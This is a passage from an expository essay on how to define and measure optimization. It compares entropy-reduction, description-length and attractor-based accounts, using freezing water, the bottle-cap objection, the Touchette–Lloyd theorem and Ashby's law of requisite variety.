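Fixing the ranking in advance isn't enough either, because physics also provides rankings. Suppose we rank the water's arrangements by energy, lowest first. We can do this without looking at the ice, and the ice still scores about 3.8 bits per molecule, because relatively few arrangements have so little energy. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar problem about the principle of least action, the law that a mechanical system follows a path on which a quantity called the action is (usually) smallest. The planets always follow a path with less action than any the commenter could have come up with, so the commenter asked whether the principle is infinitely intelligent, but got no answer.

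Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talking about optimization, and this condition does exclude the crystal. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, and saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Likewise, we can use thermodynamics and a few measured constants to predict that water can freeze at −10 °C but not at +10 °C, and how much heat it will release when it freezes. We couldn't predict either from a preference for being crystalline.

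Whether a system meets this condition depends on the observer. Yudkowsky calls the condition epistemic and grants that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human being as a set of moving parts, without needing to mention goals. For such a mind, the condition would exclude people as well as crystals. An observer who knew no thermodynamics, however, might have good reason to attribute a goal to the water.

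Yudkowsky nearly addressed the question in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. A commenter called David had suggested that an optimizer that climbs a single hill seems less powerful than one that finds the highest peak in a range. Yudkowsky replied that this was a point about effort, and that what one mind solves with "a short program like water running downhill" will stump another. He thought David's reasoning implied that playing checkers would require no optimization power, because a program had recently solved the game and could play it as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another commenter asked where, between flowing water and firing neurons, a process stops being simple and deterministic, and allowed that water might involve no optimization at all. Yudkowsky's later reply discussed only the checkers program. He called it the most powerful possible optimizer for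 its domain and said its determinism was irrelevant. He therefore couldn't exclude flowing water on the grounds that it is deterministic, but he didn't say there whether he would exclude it.

Later measures also take the goal as an input. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure goal-directedness relative to a known utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, or to a stated class of candidate functions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals in the hope of finding a more universal theory, one that would do for optimization what Shannon's did for information. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), presents evidence against the idea that preferences or utilities can yield such a theory.

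### Matching a target model

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, keeps entropy in the measure but adds a second term. He starts from the idea of an efficient code, which, like Morse code, gives short symbols to common things. The best code for a given probability model uses −log₂ q bits for a state of probability q. To optimize the world, on Wentworth's definition, is to shorten its average description in a code built for a target model. The target does the work of a preference ordering, since the states it makes probable are the ones with short codes. The average length splits into two parts:

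average code length = H(actual) + D(actual ‖ target).

H is the entropy of the world's actual distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from that distribution using a code built for the target.

Any expected-utility problem with finitely many outcomes can be written in this form. If we make each state's target probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, its code length is a constant minus its utility. Minimizing the average code length then maximizes expected utility.

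Suppose that the target for the two switches gives probability 0.97 to one state and 0.01 to each of the others, and that all four states are equally likely before the springs act.

| Situation | Favoured state | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Average code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the springs act | Either | 2.00 | 2.99 | 4.99 |
| Springs put both down | Both down | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
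| Springs put both down | Both up | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

The springs remove 2 bits of entropy whichever state the target favours. But if the target favours "both up", the average description gets 1.65 bits longer, so the springs have moved the system further from the target.

The measure also handles matching pennies. Suppose the target assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning a round and 0.2 to losing it. A player who always shows heads, and so always loses, has an average code length of 2.32 bits. Randomizing reduces this to 1.32 bits, because the divergence falls by 2 bits while the entropy of the result rises by only 1.

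Shuffling is harder to count as optimization. If the target makes every order of the pack equally likely, every order has a 226-bit code, so the average code length is 226 bits both before and after the shuffle. The entropy rises by exactly as much as the divergence from the target falls. Somebody who rates all orders equally has no reason to shuffle, unless an opponent is watching. To count the croupier's shuffle as optimization, we have to measure the divergence alone. Touchette and Lloyd list this measure, which they call relative entropy, among the alternatives to entropy reduction.

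Wentworth's definition doesn't require a separate optimizer. He notes that the successive states of an ordinary dynamical system could satisfy it, so water crystallizing in a tray qualifies if ice is the target. This remains true if we widen the system to include the air. Wentworth points out that when entropy cannot fall, as in thermodynamics, the only possible improvement is a closer match to the target, and that we can always add variables until the entropy is fixed. But if the target assigns equal probability to every state of the air, the average description shortens by as much as before, with the entire reduction now coming from lower divergence from the target.

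Here too, the target can come from physics, so nobody has to choose it by looking at the ice. It is the distribution that water settles into at the temperature of the surrounding air. In that distribution, a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy, so its code length rises linearly with its energy, and the average code length falls whenever the water gives off heat. Freezing at −10 °C shortens it by about 3.7 bits per molecule, of which 3.6 come from the water's loss of entropy and 0.14 from a closer match to the target. The 0.14 equals the rise in the total entropy of water and air.

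The match fails in air at +10 °C, where ice melts and absorbs heat. Its average description therefore gets about 3.9 bits per molecule *longer*, even though its divergence from the target falls by 0.14 bits. So water approaches this target at both temperatures, but it doesn't maximize the corresponding expected utility. Describing it as a maximizer would require assigning it different preferences at different temperatures.

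One drawback of replacing entropy with average code length is that the excess claim is no longer useful for inferring information from behaviour. In the example of the panel that can only flip switches, "both down" is the favoured state. If both switches are certain to start up, a panel stuck on "flip both" shortens the description from 6.64 bits to 0.04, a gain of 6.6 bits without any information. The fully wired panel, starting from complete uncertainty, gains only 4.95 bits. This is less than the blind maximum, so we can't use the inequality to infer anything about the 2 bits of information the wired panel had.

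This will always happen because the gain is an average over starting states and actions. Some single combination of state and action does at least as well as the average, and a blind action achieves that gain whenever the system starts in the right state. We could instead compare blind and sighted control from the same starting distribution. From complete uncertainty, no blind setting of the panel gains anything, while the wired panel gains 4.95 bits from 2 bits of information. Information then makes a difference again, but one bit of it can produce more than one bit of improvement, which Touchette and Lloyd's theorem rules out for entropy.

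## The view that crystals are weak optimizers

Some people accept that freezing water is a weak optimizer. Dovetail's wiki lists "attractors as boring optimization" among the difficult cases for any definition of optimization. Most definitions would cover even a very simple system with an attractor, but people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Dovetail's researchers write that they "tend to bite this bullet" and call attractors optimizers, though they regard agents as the more interesting class.

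Dovetail hopes for a theorem that infers an internal model from a system's behaviour. If crystals are weak optimizers, that theorem would have to start from some narrower behaviour than optimization, one that agents show and freezing water doesn't.

### Ashby's selecting machines

An older version of the view comes from *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the main passage. Ashby argues that systems generally go to equilibrium, and that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that settles down goes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. He calls this selection because the system leaves some states and stays in others. He rejected the common claim that machines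 cannot select, writing that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection."

By this standard, the springs in the box select "both down" out of four states, and water on a cold night selects ice. Ashby took the principle much further and concluded that every isolated system with fixed, deterministic laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments.

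Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes a similar claim from Ashby's book *Design for a Brain*. Shalizi thinks Ashby had a good point but overstated it, because some chaotic systems that conserve energy pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle. Ashby's claim is about isolated systems, but reversible laws can't map an isolated system's microstates into a smaller set. This objection doesn't apply to ice, because the tray gives off heat to the air.

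Gershenson and Heylighen's *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* gives the exact condition for entropy to fall, and that condition does not require a sensor. It depends on each state's total, which is the sum of the probabilities of entering that state from every state, including itself. If every total is 1, entropy cannot fall from any starting distribution. Otherwise, it will fall from at least some starting distributions. With the panel stuck on "flip both", every state of the box has a total of 1. With the springs, "both down" has a total of 4 and the other three states have totals of 0.

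Gershenson and Heylighen also argue that any dynamical system can count as self-organizing if an observer picks suitable variables and a suitable purpose. Even a gas filling its container would qualify if we chose to call the uniform state ordered. They borrow an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer: ice cream taken out of the freezer melts and reaches equilibrium with the room, but it becomes disorganized for anyone who wanted to eat it. If melting and freezing are both selection, we learn very little about ice by calling it a product of selection.

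Equilibrium is also an odd model for what living things do. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), which discusses Ashby's argument, points out that the only true equilibrium for a living organism is death.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* makes the view more specific by defining an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to a whole system, such as builders, bricks, blueprint and food in a sealed chamber. If somebody removes a wall during the night, the builders rebuild it the next day.

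Another of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. Overwriting a variable mid-run would break most programs, but this one continues from the new guess and usually gets the same answer. In the code that Flint prints, changing the guess to 10 doesn't affect the result, but changing it to 20 leads to the negative root, and changing it to 23 makes it grow without limit. Flint expects every basin to have a boundary like this, and says that a system pushed beyond it "dies".

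A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, because it ends up at the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it as it rolls. Flint calls this a weak degree of optimization. He grades systems on three scales:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how far we can separate an engine, which does the optimizing, from the object it acts on.
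- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it an optimizing system.

Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling, so the system is more robust. The system also has an obvious engine. But the robot adds new weaknesses, since flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it. A different change to its memory might retarget the system, so that the robot carries the ball to the highest point instead.

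A tree can regrow after someone cuts it at the trunk, but Flint argues that no part of it is the engine, not even its DNA, which does nothing without the rest of the cell and the rest of the tree. Changing the shape of the tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once, so he ranks the tree between the ball and the robot in retargetability.

### Grading ice, convection cells and clouds

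Water in a tray on a cold night fits Flint's definition well, though he doesn't discuss crystals. The basin contains the possible arrangements of the water, liquid or partly frozen, and the target set contains the much smaller number that are ice. If we stir the water, crack the ice or melt a hole in it, the water will still freeze as long as the air stays cold.

The basin has a gap, because clean, ice-free water at −10 °C can stay liquid for a long time. In standard nucleation theory, a crystal at this temperature has to reach a radius of roughly 5 nanometres, or ten to twenty thousand molecules, before it is more likely to grow than to shrink. Flint suggests setting a time limit for reaching the target, because every system eventually runs down. Whether clean water counts as an optimizer might depend on that limit.

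A convection cell needs a source of heat, which Flint's definition allows if we assume a power supply. If we stir the fluid, regular rolls will return, perhaps with a different width, as in Attard's simulations, just as a tree that loses a branch ends up with a different shape. The rolls are a tiny fraction of all the ways the fluid could be moving, so the target set is small. But the fluid usually has more entropy in rolls than it had when it was still. Convection can therefore be optimization in Flint's sense without any loss of entropy, because his definition depends on all the states the fluid could have started from.

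Gas clouds of many shapes contract into compact balls, and gas that moves outwards a little falls back. A cloud in balance has a total energy of −K, where K is the kinetic energy of its particles, so the edge of the basin is roughly where the cloud has gained another K and can disperse completely. The target is less clear, because fusion can halt the contraction for billions of years, but not forever.

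In the table, the first three rows follow Flint's discussion and the others apply his scales to the physical cases.

| System | Disturbances it survives | Separate engine? | Can a tiny change retarget it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Moving or pushing the ball | No | No |
| Ball and robot | Barriers as well | The robot | Yes, through the robot's memory |
| Tree | Moved soil, lost branches, a cut trunk | No | Only by editing every cell |
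| Freezing water | Stirring, cracking, local melting | No | Perhaps, with a seed crystal |
| Convection cell | Stirring | No | Perhaps, by changing the width of the rolls |
| Contracting cloud | Stirring, small outward pushes | No | No |

The best candidate for an engine in freezing water is a seed crystal, since growth starts there. But the ice around it soon does the same job, so removing the original seed then makes no difference. The cold air is necessary throughout, but so is the fuel pump in a moving car, and Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the pump is the true "engine of locomotion". In a cloud, all the particles pull on one another, so none stands out as the engine.

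### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* contains the best-known objection to generous definitions of optimization. The objection applies to definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan credits at least half of the bottle cap example to Abram Demski.

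If a bottle of water had no lid, or a lid with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. These definitions therefore imply that a lid screwed onto the bottle is optimizing for the water to stay in. Filan says the lid is just a rigid object, designed by some optimizer that wanted the water to stay there, and isn't itself optimizing for that.

Filan didn't find the lid example entirely convincing, because Yudkowsky's definition already excludes the lid, which is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal. But he was uncomfortable relying on that exclusion, because he thought a system that optimizes badly, in complicated but predictable ways, should still count as an optimizer. He therefore added the example of his liver. Without it he would die and stop earning money, and hardly any change to how it works would make him richer, but it seems wrong to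 say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Filan wants a definition based on how a system works internally, partly so that people could check whether AI software is an optimizer before running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition.

Flint argues that the capped bottle is not an optimizing system because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts in the bottle and stays there. His second reason is that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He adds that this is the same point, because if stray molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target set. He thinks we should ask only whether the whole system of person and economy is optimizing, not whether the liver is.

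Neither reason excludes a crystal. Freezing water moves from a larger set of arrangements to a smaller one, and a molecule knocked out of the ice can be replaced by another from the liquid. Flint compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together but don't move into that arrangement from a wide range of others. But a granite rock would have passed his test while it was crystallizing from magma.

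The bottle cap isn't a counterexample to measuring optimization by entropy reduction either, because water that stays in the bottle has the same entropy at the end as at the beginning. The cap seems to reduce entropy only if we compare the bottle with an uncapped one.

One reader of Flint's essay objected that his verdict on the bottle depends on how he defines the basin. If a bottle in a sealed room had a cap that let water molecules in but not out, all the water in the room would end up in the bottle. The system would still fail Flint's test if the basin included only the arrangements with all the water already inside. (No passive cap could do this at a uniform temperature without breaking the second law, but an open bottle kept much colder than the room would collect water by condensation.) The obvious remedy is to define the basin as every state from which the system reaches the target.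 Freezing water then still passes the test, and a bottle with an ordinary cap still fails.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan finds that the definitions he had criticized can also miss real optimizers. He imagines playing Go well while the master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Filan's side would be more likely to win if he vanished, but he is still optimizing to win. He thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer in this case.

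### How small the target has to be

If every system qualified as an optimizing system, the term would be useless, so it matters whether Flint's definition excludes anything besides the bottle cap. He says that it excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. It also excludes a satellite, he says, because a satellite pushed out of its orbit doesn't return. (Elsewhere in the essay, though, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of an attractor.)

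The reader who proposed the one-way cap disputes both cases. On a table with no friction, the balls would nearly always end up in the pockets eventually. We could therefore treat "all balls in the pockets" as the target and friction as a disturbance that stops them from reaching it. Similarly, air drag brings a satellite down, so the satellite tends to end up as burnt wreckage on the ground.

The billiard table seems to qualify even with friction, because the balls always come to rest. If we distinguish velocities to the nearest centimetre per second, up to 5 metres per second, each ball has nearly 800,000 possible velocities. When sixteen balls stop, uncertainty about their velocities can therefore fall by over 300 bits. Flint includes velocity when he discusses the ball in the valley, so he would need a reason to count only positions here.

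Another complaint is that "smaller" has no fixed meaning. It is unclear, for example, whether a target set that leaves out just one state of the whole space is small enough. We could measure how much smaller the target set is by taking the base-2 logarithm of the basin's size divided by the target set's. But if all states in the basin are equally likely at the start, and all states in the target set are equally likely at the end, this is the number of bits of entropy lost, so ice would again score higher than the builders.

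The ratio also depends on which variables we include. Flint says that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all of its possible states are close to maximum entropy. The same argument applies to the tray and the cold air in a sealed chamber. Freezing raises their total entropy, so the states with ice and slightly warmer air vastly outnumber those with liquid water.

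The argument even applies to the ball in the valley. Suppose that the valley is 100 metres square and we locate the ball to the nearest centimetre. Its position can then lose at most 27 bits of entropy. But a 100-gram ball that comes to rest a metre lower than it started gives off about a joule of heat, which adds more than 3 × 10²⁰ bits to its surroundings. Flint can keep the ball as an example only by ignoring this heat, and if we also ignore the heat from the tray, ice qualifies too.

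*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's ideas to a simpler world, a grid of live and dead cells that follow a fixed rule. Four live cells in a square form a stable block. If one of them dies, it comes back at the next step, because a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. This is a little like a crystal filling a gap in its lattice. An empty board is also robust, because a few stray live cells often die out on it. But if that makes the empty board an optimizing system, then any finite pattern is one too, since stray cells can also die out elsewhere on its board.

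It is also hard to say why ice should be a *weak* optimizer. Flint relies mainly on robustness, which he measures partly by the number of dimensions along which we can disturb a system. Eighteen grams of water has three such dimensions for each molecule's position, or nearly 2 × 10²⁴ in all, while a ball's position and velocity give only a few. By that count, ice is a much stronger optimizer than the ball.

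The robot has a different advantage in that it can deal with many kinds of obstacle. It can lift the ball over a barrier, whereas water on a hot stove has no other way to freeze. A commenter on Filan's post made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap.

A review beneath *The ground of optimization* connects this advantage to learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer also argues that Flint's condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays in its basin will reach the target anyway. Without that condition, Flint's definition is just the ordinary definition of an attractor, which would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming. If the reviewer is right, ice differs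 from an agent in more than degree, contrary to Flint's suggestion, because ice doesn't learn at all.

### Whether anything can retarget ice

Flint treats retargetability as a matter of degree, but some people would require it. In an online discussion, one commenter refused to call water flowing downhill an optimization process because it is hard to imagine giving "downhill" a different meaning. By contrast, changing the environment changes which organisms natural selection favours, and training can change what a rational agent wants. Another participant replied that flowing water can find low points on any surface we choose to build. The first commenter had already allowed that a similar case, iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, might count.

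If changing the surroundings is enough, then we can retarget freezing water by raising the pressure. Above about 2,100 atmospheres, water freezes into other, denser kinds of ice. Changing the temperature is a poor way to do it, because in air at +10 °C the water ends up liquid, which has more possible arrangements than ice. The pressure change isn't the microscopic change that Flint has in mind, though, since it has to act on all the water, much as a change to a tree's leaves has to reach all its cells.

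A seed crystal comes much closer. Sodium chlorate forms left-handed and right-handed crystals, which are mirror images, and a still solution produces roughly equal numbers of both. But if someone adds one left-handed crystal and stirs the solution, nearly all the new crystals can come out left-handed, because fragments of the first one act as seeds. Chip manufacturers also use a seed a few millimetres wide to set the orientation of a silicon crystal that may weigh over 100 kilograms. Measured to the nearest degree, a silicon crystal has about 600,000 distinct orientations, so the seed determines about 19 bits, compared with the 27 bits needed to tell the robot which square centimetre of the valley to aim for.

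Whether the seed retargets the crystal depends on how we define the target set. If the set includes silicon crystals of every orientation, the seed only affects which one we get, just as cutting off a branch affects the final shape of a tree. If the set includes only one orientation, a different seed gives the system a different target. Flint's definition allows either choice. A chip manufacturer would presumably choose the second, because a crystal with the wrong orientation is useless to it.

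Even so, a seed can only select from arrangements in which silicon atoms would stay put anyway, whereas the robot can carry the ball halfway up the side of the valley and hold it there, where it would not stay on its own.

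## The view that a system's own contribution can be subtracted

A chip manufacturer who dips a seed crystal into molten silicon doesn't need to know where the silicon atoms are, because the same seed produces the same crystal orientation however the atoms in the melt are arranged. Water freezes on a cold night with nobody controlling it. Someone who wants to infer information from behaviour can accept both points and still keep part of the inference. They work out how much entropy a system can lose when nothing has information about it, subtract that amount from the total entropy reduction, and ask what the remainder implies.

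Touchette (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, explains the idea with a railway signalman, an example adapted from Norbert Wiener. Two tracks merge into one at a junction that can connect only one of them at a time. If trains are equally likely to come from either track, the signalman needs one bit of information per train to set the junction. With eight tracks he needs three bits, and with one he needs none. Other junctions connect both incoming tracks to the outgoing one permanently, so every train ends up on the same line. These junctions also remove one bit of uncertainty about which track a train is on, but they don't need a signalman who knows where it came from.

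### The theorem and its proof

Touchette and Lloyd turn this observation into a theorem. For any initial distribution and any fixed list of actions,

ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind maximum) + I(X;C).

Here X is the system's initial state and C is the controller's setting, which fixes the rule the system follows. Moving the blind maximum to the left-hand side gives the excess claim. We can ignore controllers that choose their settings at random when calculating the blind maximum. A random choice adds uncertainty about which rule applied, so the best single setting always does at least as well.

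Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 proof relied on the conservation of entropy in a closed system. Their 2004 proof needs only probability theory and works by sorting the possible cases by action. B denotes the blind maximum.

1. Take only the occasions on which the controller chooses a particular action c. On those occasions the system's initial state has the distribution p(x|c), which reflects whatever the controller had to go on.
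2. The system then follows the rule for c, exactly as it would if the controller were stuck on c. This is the same as blind control of a system that starts with the distribution p(x|c), so the entropy cannot fall by more than B: H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ B.
3. This holds for every action, so it holds on average: H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B.
4. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. So H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and therefore H(X|C) − H(X′) ≤ B.
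5. Adding H(X) − H(X|C), which is the mutual information, to both sides gives H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

The proof treats a controller that observes the system as a collection of blind controllers, each handling the cases assigned to it. Information helps only by sorting the cases beforehand, and the mutual information is the amount of entropy this sorting removes.

A controller can waste its information at step 4. The panel that flips the second switch whenever the first is up wastes its 1 bit this way. The first switch stays where it was, so the final positions show what the panel did, and the cases remain as distinct as they were before the sorting. Touchette and Lloyd show that when every action changes the entropy by the same amount, a controller gets the full benefit of its information exactly when the final state gives no information about which action it took.

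Touchette points out that a controller could calculate the system's present state from knowledge of the system's past instead of measuring it with a sensor. The controller's actions would still depend on that state, so it would still count as sighted.

### Why the blind maximum covers every starting point

Step 2 compares sighted control with blind control that starts from p(x|c), not from the original distribution. Touchette uses a particle in a box to show that the theorem is false if both start from the original distribution. That version would have been more convenient, because we could then measure the baseline by disconnecting the sensor and running the system again.

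Suppose the box has eight positions and the particle is equally likely to be in any of them. The controller has two actions. One pushes a piston into the left half. If the particle is in that half, it ends up in the leftmost position, but if it is in the right half, it escapes and is equally likely to end up anywhere in the box. The other action does the same with left and right swapped.

A controller that learns which half contains the particle has 1 bit of information. It always squeezes the correct half, so the particle ends up at one end of the box or the other with equal probability, and the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1. A blind controller squeezes the wrong half half the time, and the entropy falls only to 2.22 bits. Adding the 1 bit of information to the blind controller's reduction of 0.78 bits gives 1.78 bits, which is less than the sighted controller's reduction of 2 bits.

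The discrepancy grows with the box. With 1,024 positions, sighted control removes 9 bits and blind control about 4, so a single bit of information accounts for a difference of 5 bits. (With six positions or fewer, the convenient version happens to hold.)

The actual theorem still holds because a blind squeeze works very well when the particle starts in the correct half. If the particle is equally likely to be in any of the four left-hand positions, pushing the piston into the left half removes all 2 bits of entropy. The blind maximum is therefore at least 2 bits, so with 1 bit of information, the theorem's upper limit on entropy reduction is at least 3 bits.

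Touchette adds that we don't always have to search every possible distribution. The proof uses only the original distribution and those that remain after each reading of the sensor, so it is enough to take the maximum over these. This shortcut helps an engineer who built the sensor, but not someone who is watching a system to find out whether it has a sensor.

### Three games with five-bit strings

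How much we can infer depends on the size of the baseline. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, so the initial entropy is 5 bits. A player makes a move, perhaps after seeing some of the string, and the computer then produces a new string by a fixed rule.

In the first game, the computer produces 00000 whatever the string was and whatever the player does, so the entropy always falls by 5 bits. A player who sees nothing gets the same result, so the blind maximum is also 5 bits, and the theorem implies only that the player has at least zero bits of information. The player may have seen the whole string or none of it. Adding a move that leaves the string alone would not change the blind maximum, because a blind player could still choose a move that erases the string.

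In the second game, the player chooses which of the five bits to flip. Each move maps the 32 possible strings to 32 distinct strings, so no blind move can lower the entropy. The blind maximum is therefore zero, and every bit of entropy reduction requires a bit of information. A player who sees three of the bits can flip those that are 1, which fixes all three at 0 and removes 3 bits of entropy.

The same accounting works for unreliable information. Touchette and Lloyd calculate what happens to a single bit when the sensor sometimes misreads it. If a sensor is wrong 10% of the time and the player flips every bit that reads as 1, each bit ends up as 0 with 90% probability. Its entropy falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47, which equals the mutual information between the bit and the sensor's reading. A sensor that is always wrong is as good as a perfect one by this measure, because the string always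 ends up as 11111 and the entropy falls by the full 5 bits. But if each bit was already 0 with 90% probability before the game, the sensor that errs 10% of the time would supply 0.21 bits of information about each one, and acting on it in the same way would leave the entropy unchanged.

In the third game, the player guesses the string. If the guess is right, the computer produces 00000. If it is wrong, the computer returns the original string. A blind player who always guesses 11111 merges that string with 00000 and leaves the other thirty unchanged. The result then identifies the original string unless it is 00000, which could have begun as 00000 or 11111. That is at most one bit of uncertainty, so a blind guess can remove at most one bit. It reaches this maximum if those two strings are the only possibilities and are equally likely.

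A blind guess achieves much less than that when all 32 strings are equally likely, as they are in the original distribution. The table shows what happens if the player sees the first few bits and guesses that the rest are all 1s.

| Bits seen | Chance of a right guess | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Least information that the theorem implies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
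| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Certain | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The fifth bit of information increases the entropy reduction by 2.83 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's limit allows this because it applies to the total reduction, which can exceed the blind maximum by at most the total number of bits of information. With a blind maximum of 1 bit, five bits of information would permit a reduction of 6 bits. The increase may look like a violation because Touchette and Lloyd summarize their result by saying that each bit of information is worth at most one bit of extra reduction, which sounds like a limit on each additional bit.

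The theorem's lower bound is also far too low for the player who sees four bits, at only 1.17 bits. An observer can get a closer estimate by having the computer pick only from the sixteen strings that end in 1. This player is then always right and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem implies at least 3 bits of information. Alternatively, the observer could keep the original distribution and record the guesses as well as the results. Step 3 of the proof then gives a lower bound of 3.06 bits, without the loss in step 4. But an observer who can compare the guesses with the strings can measure the mutual information directly, and so has little need for the theorem.

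The inference becomes more precise if a wrong guess makes the computer produce one of the 31 other strings at random, instead of returning the original. The blind maximum then falls to zero. If we test the same player on strings that end in 1, the entropy again falls by 4 bits, but the theorem now implies that the player has at least 4 bits of information, which is exactly how much it has.

### Where freezing fits

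A tray of water freezing on a cold night resembles the first game, because a single rule takes a great many arrangements to comparatively few. Eighteen grams of water lose about 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits when they freeze at −10 °C. Any controller we assigned to the tray would have only one setting, so its mutual information with the water would be zero. The blind maximum is at least 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits, and in fact much more, since it also covers trays that start full of steam. Subtracting that maximum from the water's entropy loss leaves nothing, so the theorem doesn't imply that anything had information about the water.

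Touchette and Lloyd allowed for such cases from the beginning when they remarked that information "would not be needed" if the controller could use dissipative dynamics.

Freezing is therefore compatible with the excess claim, but this gives the claim little support. With a single setting, the theorem reduces to the statement that a tray can't lose more entropy than the most it can lose, so no uncontrolled tray could be a counterexample. The theorem is nontrivial only when a controller has at least two settings and we know what each of them does.

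The manufacturer does choose the seed crystal, and that choice determines about 19 bits of the result. But a manufacturer who always uses the same seed is a blind controller, so those 19 bits count toward the blind maximum, along with the entropy that the silicon loses by solidifying. The crystal's orientation carries information about the seed, but the theorem concerns the controller's information about the *initial state of the system*, and here the manufacturer has none.

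### Shells, parries and buffers

The distinction between passive and informed regulation is much older than the theorem. *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 9* (2019) reproduces a passage from a 1956 textbook by Ashby, who describes a good regulator as one that stops disturbances from affecting a few essential variables, such as those an animal must keep within limits to survive. At one extreme, the regulator is what he calls a "simple passive block". A tortoise's shell reduces various blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, and bark does the same for a tree. His example of the other extreme is a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust.

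Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to the fencer. If every thrust needs its own parry, a fencer who responds to two different thrusts in the same way will get two different results, and one of them will be painful. Perfect defence therefore requires at least as many responses as there are kinds of attack. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes the shell as a separate term:

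V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V is variety, which we can measure as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the disturbance, R is the regulator's response, E is the resulting state of the essential variables, and K is the variety that passive buffering removes. Suppose an animal faces sixteen kinds of attack, or 4 bits of variety. Without a shell, it needs sixteen responses to keep its essential variables constant. If a shell makes the attacks feel alike in groups of four, K is 2 bits and four responses are enough.

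A large repertoire is no use to a fencer who can't see the sword, however. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a companion page, credits the cybernetician Aulin with adding a term for this kind of ignorance:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the disturbance. It is zero if the disturbance fully determines the response, and equal to H(R) if the regulator responds at random. But H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, so we can rearrange the law as

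H(D) − H(E) ≤ K + I(D;R).

The law has the same form as the theorem of Touchette and Lloyd, but with buffering in place of the most entropy a controller can remove without observing the system. The main difference is that the law compares disturbances with their effects on an animal, while the theorem compares one system before and after an action.

Aulin-Ahmavaara (1979), in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, extended Ashby's theory to human societies and examined the conditions under which they have classes and hierarchies. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related his law to Shannon's theorem about a correction channel, a second line that carries corrections to a noisy message. How much noise this channel can remove depends on how much information it can carry. A blind controller is like someone trying to correct a message without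 a correction channel.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it. The buffering term, K, helps explain this complaint, because no animal could violate the law if K is whatever makes the inequality hold. The blind maximum is less flexible, because we have to calculate it from a list of actions and their effects before looking at what the controller achieved. The theorem is mathematics, so no observation could refute it, but an observation could show that our list was wrong.

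Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones are a more familiar example of the contrast between the shell and the fencer. Earplugs muffle sound, but nothing about them depends on what the sound is. Noise-cancelling headphones also muffle sound passively, but they have microphones that pick up the noise and loudspeakers that play an inverted copy that largely cancels it. Their internal state therefore shares a good deal of information with the noise.

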